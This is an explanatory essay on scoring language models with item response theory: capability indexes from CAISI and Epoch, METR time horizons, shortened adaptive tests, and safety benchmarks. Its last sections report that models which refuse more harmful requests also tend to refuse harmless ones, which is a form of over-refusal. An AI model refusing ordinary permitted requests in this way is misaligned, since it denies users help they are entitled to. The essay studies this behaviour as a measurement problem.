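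With complete results, a weighted 1PL ranks systems by their weighted pass rates, just as an unweighted one ranks them by their plain pass rates. Averaging the nine results above by domain gives 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Opus 4.6 and 63% for DeepSeek, the same order as their scores. The item response model is more useful for comparing these systems with older ones that took different benchmarks, and for estimating missing results. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the hacking challenges and used the model to estimate its 32% result for the full set.

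#### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI converts abilities from logits to points like those in chess ratings. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of passing a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds of passing any task are 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5 times DeepSeek's. On a task that GPT-5.5 passes 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, and DeepSeek's are 9 / 12.5 = 0.72 to 1, a 42% chance. DeepSeek's chance is 7% on a task that GPT-5.5 passes half the time and 89% on one that GPT-5.5 passes 99% of the time.

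The tripling is probably rounded. In a later report, CAISI equates 400 points with a tenfold increase in the odds, so 200 points multiply them by about 3.2. The 460-point gap then multiplies the odds by about 14, and the 42% becomes 39%.

The results in the table look much closer than this. On the hacking challenges, where the gap is widest, GPT-5.5's overall odds were only about five times DeepSeek's. Averaging over easy and hard tasks explains some of the discrepancy. Suppose GPT-5.5 passes half of a benchmark's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. If DeepSeek's odds were 12.5 times lower on every task, it would pass the first half 42% of the time and the second half 1% of the time, for an average of about 21%. GPT-5.5's overall odds would then be only 3.7 times DeepSeek's. The single score is harder to reconcile with the mathematics results,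 where DeepSeek tied with GPT-5.5 on one benchmark.

#### How CAISI derived the eight-month lag

CAISI plotted the scores against release dates and fitted one straight line through the leading US systems and another through the leading Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is how much earlier US systems reached a given score, and this lag was roughly eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

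Matching a system to an older one in this way doesn't depend on the scale's units. If someone stretched the upper half of the scale, DeepSeek would still match GPT-5. But the match does depend on which benchmarks are used. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its system was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. One was a mostly private version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a system rewrites a program in another language. DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 and 16 percentage points on these two, and by 14 on the hacking challenges. It matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics. Averaging only those two domains would put DeepSeek at 89% and Opus 4.6 at 88%.

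No method of combining scores can settle which of these comparisons is right. If a developer reports mainly the benchmarks that suit its system, or publishes only good results, an item response model will overestimate the system's ability. The scores also cannot show why DeepSeek did worse on the other tests. It may have tuned its system to well-known benchmarks, or the system may really be weaker at long agentic tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. This uncertainty is a larger version of the gap NIST described between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and CAISI's margins of ±28 points do not cover it.

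#### The GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) applied the same method to another Chinese open-weight system. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, it performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI fitted a separate 1PL model for cybersecurity, so the scores can't be compared between the two charts, but the lags in months can.

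The trend lines, which the appendix describes in more detail, start with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning system, and use only systems that scored higher than every earlier system from the same country. A shaded band around each line shows which straight trends are consistent with the data at the 95% level. The band assumes that the trend is steady and doesn't test whether it is.

The overall scale again used 35 systems, this time on 15 benchmarks. Six were older tests, such as MMLU-Pro, that help link the systems. The abstract puzzles, which had a fifth of the weight in May, were no longer included. The two reports therefore measure somewhat different mixtures of skills under the same name, overall capability.

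Scores also depended on test conditions. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### Benchmarks as items: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Three of them work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the paper. Epoch AI says that the index is its own independent product. The formula is

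score = σ(a(θ − b)),

where the score is the fraction of a benchmark that a system passes, and the difficulty b and slope a describe the whole benchmark. This looks like the 2PL, but the slope has a different meaning. It mainly reflects how widely the difficulties of the benchmark's tasks are spread. If they run from trivial to nearly impossible, the score rises slowly as ability increases, and the slope is shallow.

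Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which covered only 19% of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They left out systems with three scores or fewer. Most of the gaps depend on difficulty, as in Kang's simulations, because few people run old systems on new, hard benchmarks or new systems on old, easy ones.

The abilities, difficulties and slopes were chosen to minimise the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a penalty for extreme values. The scale was fixed by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability was estimated at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The newest benchmarks probably seem harder than they are, because few systems had done well on them, and scores near zero show that a benchmark is hard but give little information about how hard.

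For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A system needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Since developers may publish only their better results, Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It warns that open-weight systems may be tuned more aggressively to benchmarks, in which case the index understates how far they are behind the best closed systems.

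#### Does it agree with CAISI?

The two approaches give very similar results for the Chinese systems. In data from August 2026, Epoch AI scores DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, with a 90% interval from 147.5 to 151.2, close to GPT-5's 150. GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3, with overlapping intervals. Epoch also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning systems appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 9.4-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 equals about eight months of progress, the same as CAISI's estimate.

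This is good evidence that working with whole benchmarks does not ruin the comparison. The evidence isn't fully independent, because both organisations use GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and problems from the OTIS mock AIME.

#### Current values and why they move

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This score was above the earlier trend for reasoning systems. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had both scored 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

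Epoch fits the index to all its data at once, so a system's score can change when other systems' results arrive. Epoch has also changed the method. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) introduced a version intended to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between systems. Comparing scores from the same release of the index is therefore safer than comparing scores from different releases.

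Tim H (2026) soon criticised the Bayesian version in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, arguing that the results depend on how Epoch treats perfect scores. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so an analyst working on that scale has to replace it with a slightly lower score. Replacing it with 99% gives 4.6 logits, while 99.9% gives 6.9. The data do not favour either choice, and the best systems have the most scores of 100%.

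A broader criticism concerns the spacing of the scores. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues instead, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that modelling assumptions dictate the intervals, as they do for IQ. I think Lewis is right, because an analyst could stretch the top of the scale and adjust the curves to match without changing the predictions. Rankings and statements that one system matches another would still hold, but a claim that progress has sped up might not.

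#### How Anthropic uses it

At least one leading laboratory, Anthropic, uses the index to look for such a speed-up. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the system's abilities and risks, includes an internal version of the index (Anthropic, 2026). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page summarising the card's section on the index, reports that Anthropic combined Epoch's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and about 300 systems. Few results connect the internal and public benchmarks, and the scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

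Anthropic divided the slope of the recent trend by the slope of the earlier one. *Overview*, a page on the same website, reports that progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two trends. Anthropic attributed the speedup to human research and concluded, with less confidence than before, that the system had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

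The width of that range is a reason for caution. Ho and colleagues had already tested a similar method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected speed-up as a reason to investigate further. On real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024, just short of the doubling they counted as a detection. Anthropic's data and method differ, so its false-alarm rate may be higher or lower.

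### How much should each benchmark count?

When whole benchmarks are the items, the score depends on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would have roughly twice the influence on the score, even though the evidence would be the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer question-level data, but many developers do not publish it. CAISI's rule has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as a domain.

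Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tried to reduce the influence of overlapping benchmarks automatically, by giving less weight to any benchmark whose written description was similar to many others. Their data came from developers' announcements and covered 354 system configurations and 148 benchmarks, with scores for 10% of the possible pairs. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, systems moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights and 0.63 under their weights. Both shifts are small in a list of 354, though they could matter near the top.

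Missing results complicate the correction. If five near-copies share the weight of one benchmark and a system has a result for only one of them, that result gets a fifth of the weight intended for the group. Lin and Lin found that their method could then do worse than equal weighting. In their tests, calculating the weights separately for each system, using only the benchmarks it has results for, removed the problem.

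Using the full pool of benchmarks instead of a selected set of ten improved predictions of how systems would rank on benchmarks left out of the fit. The average rank correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for systems with at least three scores in the selected set. The new weights made almost no difference to this figure, so their benefit is protection against duplicates. A plain linear model predicted the missing rankings about as well as the item response curves did.

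Whichever of these rules is used, someone still has to decide what the score is for. Someone worried about cyberattacks has good reason to give hacking tasks more than the one-fifth weight they get under an equal split, and no statistical test can show that the equal split is correct.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a related model in which the time a task takes a skilled person stands in for its difficulty. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it passes half the time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the system's horizon, the chance of passing is

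P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

The logarithm of h acts as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. METR gets t by timing or estimating human work, so it doesn't have to infer the difficulty from other systems' results. The slope β describes how quickly a system's success falls as tasks get longer. Each system has its own β, whereas the 2PL gives each item its own slope.

The odds that a system passes a task of length t are (h / t)^β, where h is its 50% horizon and β is its slope. A system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has 4 to 1 odds of passing a 30-minute task, or an 80% chance, and a 20% chance of passing an eight-hour task. A system with the same horizon but a slope of 0.5 has only a 67% chance on the 30-minute task, and its chance reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as seven and a half minutes. We can therefore tell little from a 50% horizon alone about which jobs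 a system can do reliably.

A scale in hours is easier to understand than one in points, and its zero does not move when new systems arrive. But it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems. Human judgments of difficulty can be a poor guide, as shown by the difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond, which barely tracked the systems' results. Time is a better guide across a wide range of software tasks, but two tasks that each take people an hour may still differ greatly in difficulty for a system.

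The time horizon and the ECI agree well across systems. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the systems with both measures, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a similar prediction from GPQA-Diamond alone. On their scale, a gain of 0.19 in ability corresponds to a doubling of the horizon, and the best systems were gaining 0.55 a year, which implies a doubling about every four months. METR's researchers had also found signs that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. When Epoch launched the ECI, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points.

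That relationship may not hold for today's systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported rapid gains and growing difficulty in measuring them. Any time horizon becomes unreliable once a system passes nearly all the tasks, because the estimate then depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Adding longer tasks would help, but people have to complete them too, or at least estimate how long they would take.

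### Is there really one general ability?

CAISI's overall score and the ECI are both based on the assumption that one number can summarise a system. Considerable evidence supports this as an approximation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories correlated at 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for those in the same category.

Correlations like these can be misleading. Epoch AI points out that systems released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks correlate strongly even when they rank current systems differently. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together as children grow, but an adult's height is a poor guide to their vocabulary.

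Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that explain the most variation. The first component explained about half the variation and gave positive weight to all its main benchmarks, as a general ability should. The second was only borderline significant. Systems that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled them in using the scores of similar systems, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

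Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini systems did better than predicted on GeoBench.

A much larger data set gives an even stronger general dimension, but probably because of which systems it includes. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,272 systems and 13,232 questions in 56 subjects from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. The median correlation between subjects was 0.916. About 98% of the systems were community-made variants of a fairly small number of originals, and the systems ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). A large system will usually beat a small one in both law and physics, which raises the correlation between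 subjects. The data are much weaker evidence about whether two leading systems of similar overall strength have the same strengths and weaknesses across subjects.

Xie and colleagues fit a 2PL model with a separate ability for each of 56 subjects, and define general ability as the set of scores closest, on average, to all the subject scores. A penalty pulls the subject scores towards the general ones. College physics has only 91 questions, so its scores draw on information from the other subjects. Professional law has 1,534, and in a single pooled model it would influence the overall score far more than physics would.

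Epoch also publishes separate scores for some domains, and these can reverse the overall ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The overall score would mislead a company choosing a system to write code, even though it is a fair average.

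Even a system at the top of every domain may not be good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six systems on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. The index shows which systems are more capable, but no score on it means that a system is good enough for a job.

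There is also disagreement about what the general dimension is. Epoch's analysis of Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance, so a developer that improves it improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Scores rise together in both worlds, so a dominant first component isn't evidence for one over the other.

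The distinction matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. In a deep world, a high score predicts success on them, while in a contingent world it mainly shows that developers worked hard on the benchmarks. Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not bring exceptional results in mathematics. A better test would check whether general ability predicts results on an unusual, unpublished benchmark. PortBench comes fairly close, and DeepSeek did worse on it than its results on public coding tests would suggest. But one system's result on one benchmark cannot settle the question, and outsiders rarely know what a developer trained its system to do.

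## How many test questions does a score need?

Running one language model through HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, takes over 4,000 GPU hours or $10,000 in fees, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). A few dozen well-chosen questions can often rank systems in roughly the same order as thousands, provided that the systems resemble those used to calibrate the questions. For systems much stronger than those, a larger random sample is usually safer.

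### How much information an item gives

Under the 2PL, the information that an item gives about a system's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the system's chance of passing. As in the earlier worked example, where a was 1, the standard error is one divided by the square root of the items' total information.

| Ability minus difficulty, in logits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
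|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, a = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Information, a = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Information, a = 2 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

Suppose a tester wants a standard error of 0.2 logits, which requires 25 units of information. With a discrimination of 1, 100 items are enough if the system has an even chance of passing each one. If it has a 98% chance on each, the tester needs nearly 1,300. An item that nearly every system passes adds little information because the tester could have predicted the result. An item whose difficulty is two logits below the system's ability gives less information with a discrimination of 2 than with a discrimination of 1.

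Results on real items are also correlated, even after allowing for ability. If the average correlation between pairs of items is ρ, n equally informative items give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.001, 1,000 items give as much information as about 500 independent ones, and no number of items can give more than 1,000 independent ones would.

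### Choosing a fixed set in advance

The simplest way to shorten a test is to give every system the same subset of questions. Maia Polo and colleagues did this for MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, using results from 395 language models. They fitted a version of the 2PL with several abilities, sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar difficulties and required abilities, and kept the most typical question from each. To estimate a system's full pass rate, they combined its results on those 100 questions, weighted by cluster size, with the fitted 2PL's predictions for the rest.

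The estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and almost never by more than 4. The average error was about the same when Maia Polo and colleagues calibrated on older systems and tested on the newest ones. But those systems had come out within a few weeks of each other, and the paper warns that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause larger errors.

Alex Kipnis and colleagues created another fixed set, metabench, in 2025. They divided the range of abilities into bands and chose the most informative item for each. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) notes that this method needs results from many systems to calibrate the items well.

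### Adaptive testing

A fixed set has to suit weak and strong systems alike. Adaptive testing, which some professional licensing exams use, chooses the items separately for each system:

1. Start with an ability estimate of zero.
2. Pick the unused item that gives the most information at the current estimate.
3. Run the item and update the estimate, with a prior to keep it finite after a run of passes.
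4. Repeat until the standard error falls below a target or the budget runs out.

Suppose the tester has items of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1, and uses the standard bell-curve prior. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the system passes, its estimate rises to 0.40, so the next item has a difficulty of 0.40. A second pass raises the estimate to 0.74, and a failure on the third item, which has a difficulty of 0.74, lowers it to 0.45. The standard error is then 0.76. It falls to 0.2 after about 96 items, or about 24 if the items have a discrimination of 2.

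#### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues used this procedure to follow six language models through pretraining, the main phase of training. They calibrated six older benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, on 102 other language models, then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of the six models being followed. For comparison, they also drew items at random and reported either the pass rate or the 2PL ability.

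The table gives two of their measures. Rank error is the number of places between a system's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score jumped between successive versions, relative to its overall change. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | Random items, pass rate | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
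| Rank error | Random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank error | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | Random items, pass rate | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Fluctuation | Random items, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Fluctuation | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank error came from using abilities instead of pass rates, while adaptive selection did more to reduce fluctuation. With 500 items, the rank errors were nearly equal.

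Fluid Benchmarking also did better than the earlier fixed sets. With 100 items per benchmark, its rank error was 8.7 compared with 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks, and its fluctuation was 6.1 compared with 30.5. The metabench sets, which averaged 143 items, had almost the same rank error as Fluid Benchmarking but about three times the fluctuation.

The number of items can also vary. In one trial, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring systems on a leaderboard. This took around 20 items early in one system's training and over 80 midway through. The procedure also avoided most mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination and it rarely picks such items. The sets of 100 MMLU questions it chose contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets.

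The procedure's main weakness is with systems stronger than those used in calibration. Items that no calibration system passed all get the same maximum difficulty, so they cannot be ranked by difficulty, and a stronger system soon reaches them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with newer systems.

### Predicting difficulty from a question's text

Calibrating a new question normally requires testing many systems on it. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict a question's difficulty from its text. A language model converts the question and a short description of its data set into 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula uses those to estimate the difficulty. They call this amortized calibration because the work of fitting the formula is spread over all later questions.

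The formula for predicting question difficulty was fitted with the 1PL to the results of 172 language models on 22 data sets, with 217,268 questions in total. The predicted difficulties explained the models' passes and failures about as well as ordinary calibration did, including on results left out of the fit. The formula is based on which questions the models failed, whereas the experts' labels on GPQA-Diamond reflect what people expect to be hard.

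Truong and colleagues also checked whether scores depended on the choice of questions. They gave systems sets of 100 questions chosen to be easy or hard. The ability estimates from these sets were consistent with those from the full test, while the pass rates were often far off. They also used each score to predict which of 50 new questions a system would pass. Ability estimates predicted this well, while pass rates did no better than chance. The prediction result is weak evidence against pass rates, because a pass rate assigns the same chance to every question and so cannot be used to predict which ones a system will pass.

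For adaptive testing, they simulated 200 test-takers and aimed for a reliability of 95%, meaning measurement error makes up 5% of the variation in estimated abilities. Adaptive selection needed an average of 53% fewer questions than random selection, and up to 86% fewer. As in Kang's simulations, the test-takers followed the model exactly, so savings on real systems could be smaller.

The paper also reports 95% reliability on AIR-Bench with only 31 questions, which is hard to reconcile with the formula for information. Under the 1PL, 31 questions give at most 7.75 units of information. With the spread of abilities in the simulation, that limits reliability to about 89%.

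Adaptive testing works best with a large supply of questions at every difficulty, so Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. They generated two sets of 1,000 questions for AIR-Bench and ran them on 35 language models. For the eight models kept out of calibration, ability estimates from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with estimates from the original ones. This is encouraging, but eight models is a very small sample, and people would still have to check the generated questions for errors and bias.

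### Shortening six safety tests

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety tests, where a pass means a safe response. Most of the tests contain harmful requests or questions about safe behaviour. The biology part of WMDP instead tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so a correct answer counts as unsafe.

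For each test, they set aside ten systems at random and calibrated the items on the other systems. They then ranked the ten twice, by estimated ability on the short test and by pass rate on the full test. They measured agreement as Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, averaged over 70 to 100 random choices of the ten systems. The table shows how many items the adaptive procedure needed to reach an agreement of 0.90, and the agreement reached by a random sample of the same number of items.

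| Safety test | Systems | Items in full test | Items used | Agreement: adaptive | Agreement: random | Size at which random roughly catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 9 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 (not reached) | 0.97 | 68 |
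| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 63 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 234 |

Using six items instead of 5,694 cuts the test by 99.9%, but a correlation of 0.90 is a fairly weak standard. If the short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on through all ten systems, the correlation would still be 0.94. A short test that meets this standard can separate safe systems from unsafe ones, but it cannot reliably show which of two similar systems is safer.

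Random sampling did as well as the adaptive procedure, or better, on two of the six tests. On SafetyBench, random sampling reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive procedure had not reached it with 3,000. The cause may be poor estimates of difficulty and discrimination, since only 19 systems were left to calibrate that test's 11,435 items.

Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most where items differ widely in discrimination. This held for some tests, but SimpleSafetyTests benefited clearly despite having the least variation. In several cases, a fixed set of items did nearly as well as adaptive selection. On AIR-Bench, the best fixed set of six items had an agreement of 0.89, and with 38 items the fixed set did slightly better than adaptive selection.

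They also argue that ability estimates separate systems whose pass rates are all near the maximum. On the Anthropic Red Team test, 67 of the 77 systems passed more than 95% of the items, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread arises because the ability scale widens the gaps between high pass rates. The raw results already distinguish such systems. For example, on 1,000 items, a system with a 95.7% pass rate fails 43 and a system with a 99.9% pass rate fails one.

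### Random samples and stronger systems

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against elaborate methods of selecting questions. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 systems. One experiment calibrated the methods on a random three-quarters of the systems and predicted the full pass rates of the rest. The other calibrated them on the weakest half and predicted the pass rates of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

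| Method | Similar systems: 50 items | 100 items | 200 items | Stronger systems: 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on random items | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Item response predictions | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
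| Corrected predictions | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

For similar systems, a regression on randomly chosen items beat the tinyBenchmarks method at 50 items, so careful selection was not the main source of the gains. Zhang and colleagues report an average error of 2.9 points for the regression with 50 items and 3.3 points for a random sample of 100. These averages do not quite support their conclusion that a random sample of twice the size beats every method. But doubling the random sample did match the tinyBenchmarks method, and it requires no calibration.

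For stronger systems, the regression's errors exceeded 11 points even with 200 items, because it had been trained only on weak systems and underestimated strong ones. The item response methods were much more accurate, but still slightly worse than the plain pass rate. Only one method was more accurate than the pass rate on average. It predicts the results on untested items and then corrects for its average error on the tested ones, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not push it consistently in one direction. Its advantage had disappeared by 200 items.

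Better regressions have not removed the problem. Bowyer and colleagues chose items that were closely related to the full score but not to one another, and used a regression that accounts for pairs of items. This method beat tinyBenchmarks with 30 calibration systems, though tinyBenchmarks had smaller errors with very few. Their predictions were too high for the weakest systems and too low for the strongest. They advise against using their short tests on systems much better or worse than the calibration systems.

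Neither comparison included adaptive testing, which might do better for stronger systems if the test has enough hard items with well-estimated difficulties. But such items are often missing for new systems. It would also help to know in advance which predictions to distrust. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts scores on whole benchmarks, uses disagreement between predictors as one warning sign.

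### What a short test inherits from the full test

A short test can estimate a system's score on the full test, but it can't show that the full test measures the right thing. If many of the questions have leaked into a system's training data, an accurate short test will reproduce the inflated score. Hofmann and colleagues ran a stricter check, comparing ranks across two benchmarks, but these were similar multiple-choice tests and could share the same faults. Spagliardi and colleagues did not attempt this check for safety because their benchmarks cover different kinds of harm, so there is no reason to expect the rankings to match.

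Choosing the most informative items can also remove the ones that matter most for safety. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items from their fixed sets if nearly all the calibration systems had responded to them in the same way. If every earlier system refused a request for help with a particular weapon but a new system complies, a short test without that request would miss the failure. A tester looking for dangerous exceptions has to keep such items, even though they give almost no information about how most systems rank.

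## What does it show when applied to safety tests of language models?

Safety tests of language models check whether a system refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. Item response models show that these behaviours do not lie on a single scale, so a system's average safety score can rise even as it gets worse at one of them.

The most extensive evidence comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes the results of 192 language models on eight benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

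### Eight benchmarks and how they are scored

A pass on these benchmarks means that the system behaved as the benchmark's designers wanted.

| Benchmark | What counts as a pass | What scores the response | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | Search for set phrases | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model trained as a judge | 438 |
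| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | 802 |
| AHB | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | Language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Safe handling of health requests whose harm depends on context | Search for set phrases | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Giving a truthful answer | Program that measures similarity between texts | 817 |

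Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response from each system to each item. They dropped 188 of the 5,255 items because these had no answers or the same result for every system. They compared benchmarks using the 134 systems that had a valid score on every remaining item.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the 2PL after fitting four item response models to each benchmark. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected the 1PL's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. Two common criteria that penalise extra parameters gave different results. The 2PL did better than the 1PL on every benchmark under the milder one (AIC), but the 1PL did better on seven under the stricter one (BIC). Adding a guessing floor improved the AIC only on HarmBench. They suggest that a lenient judge may sometimes pass unsafe responses there, which would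 have the same effect as lucky guesses.

The 2PL was unstable without priors. If an item happens to separate the safer systems perfectly from the others, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Priors on the discriminations and difficulties prevent this. To test the priors, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the systems into two halves and calibrated the items on each. They picked the 25 items that discriminated most in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without priors, only 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, 68% and 76% remained, so even the improved estimates exaggerated how good the best items were. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing.

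### Three dimensions instead of one

Each system now had eight ability estimates, one per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for a smaller number of underlying dimensions using factor analysis, which searches for the dimensions that best reproduce the correlations between scores. One dimension explained 47% of the variance in the eight abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

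- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB lie at one end of this dimension and OR-Bench-Hard lies at the other. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks largely duplicate each other. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77.
- **Truthfulness.** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define this dimension, which had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).
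- **Contextual harm.** AdvBench and Health-ORSC define this dimension, which had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The negative correlations mean that systems that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But a correlation of −0.7 leaves about half the variation in one score unexplained by the other, so some systems do better than others on both.

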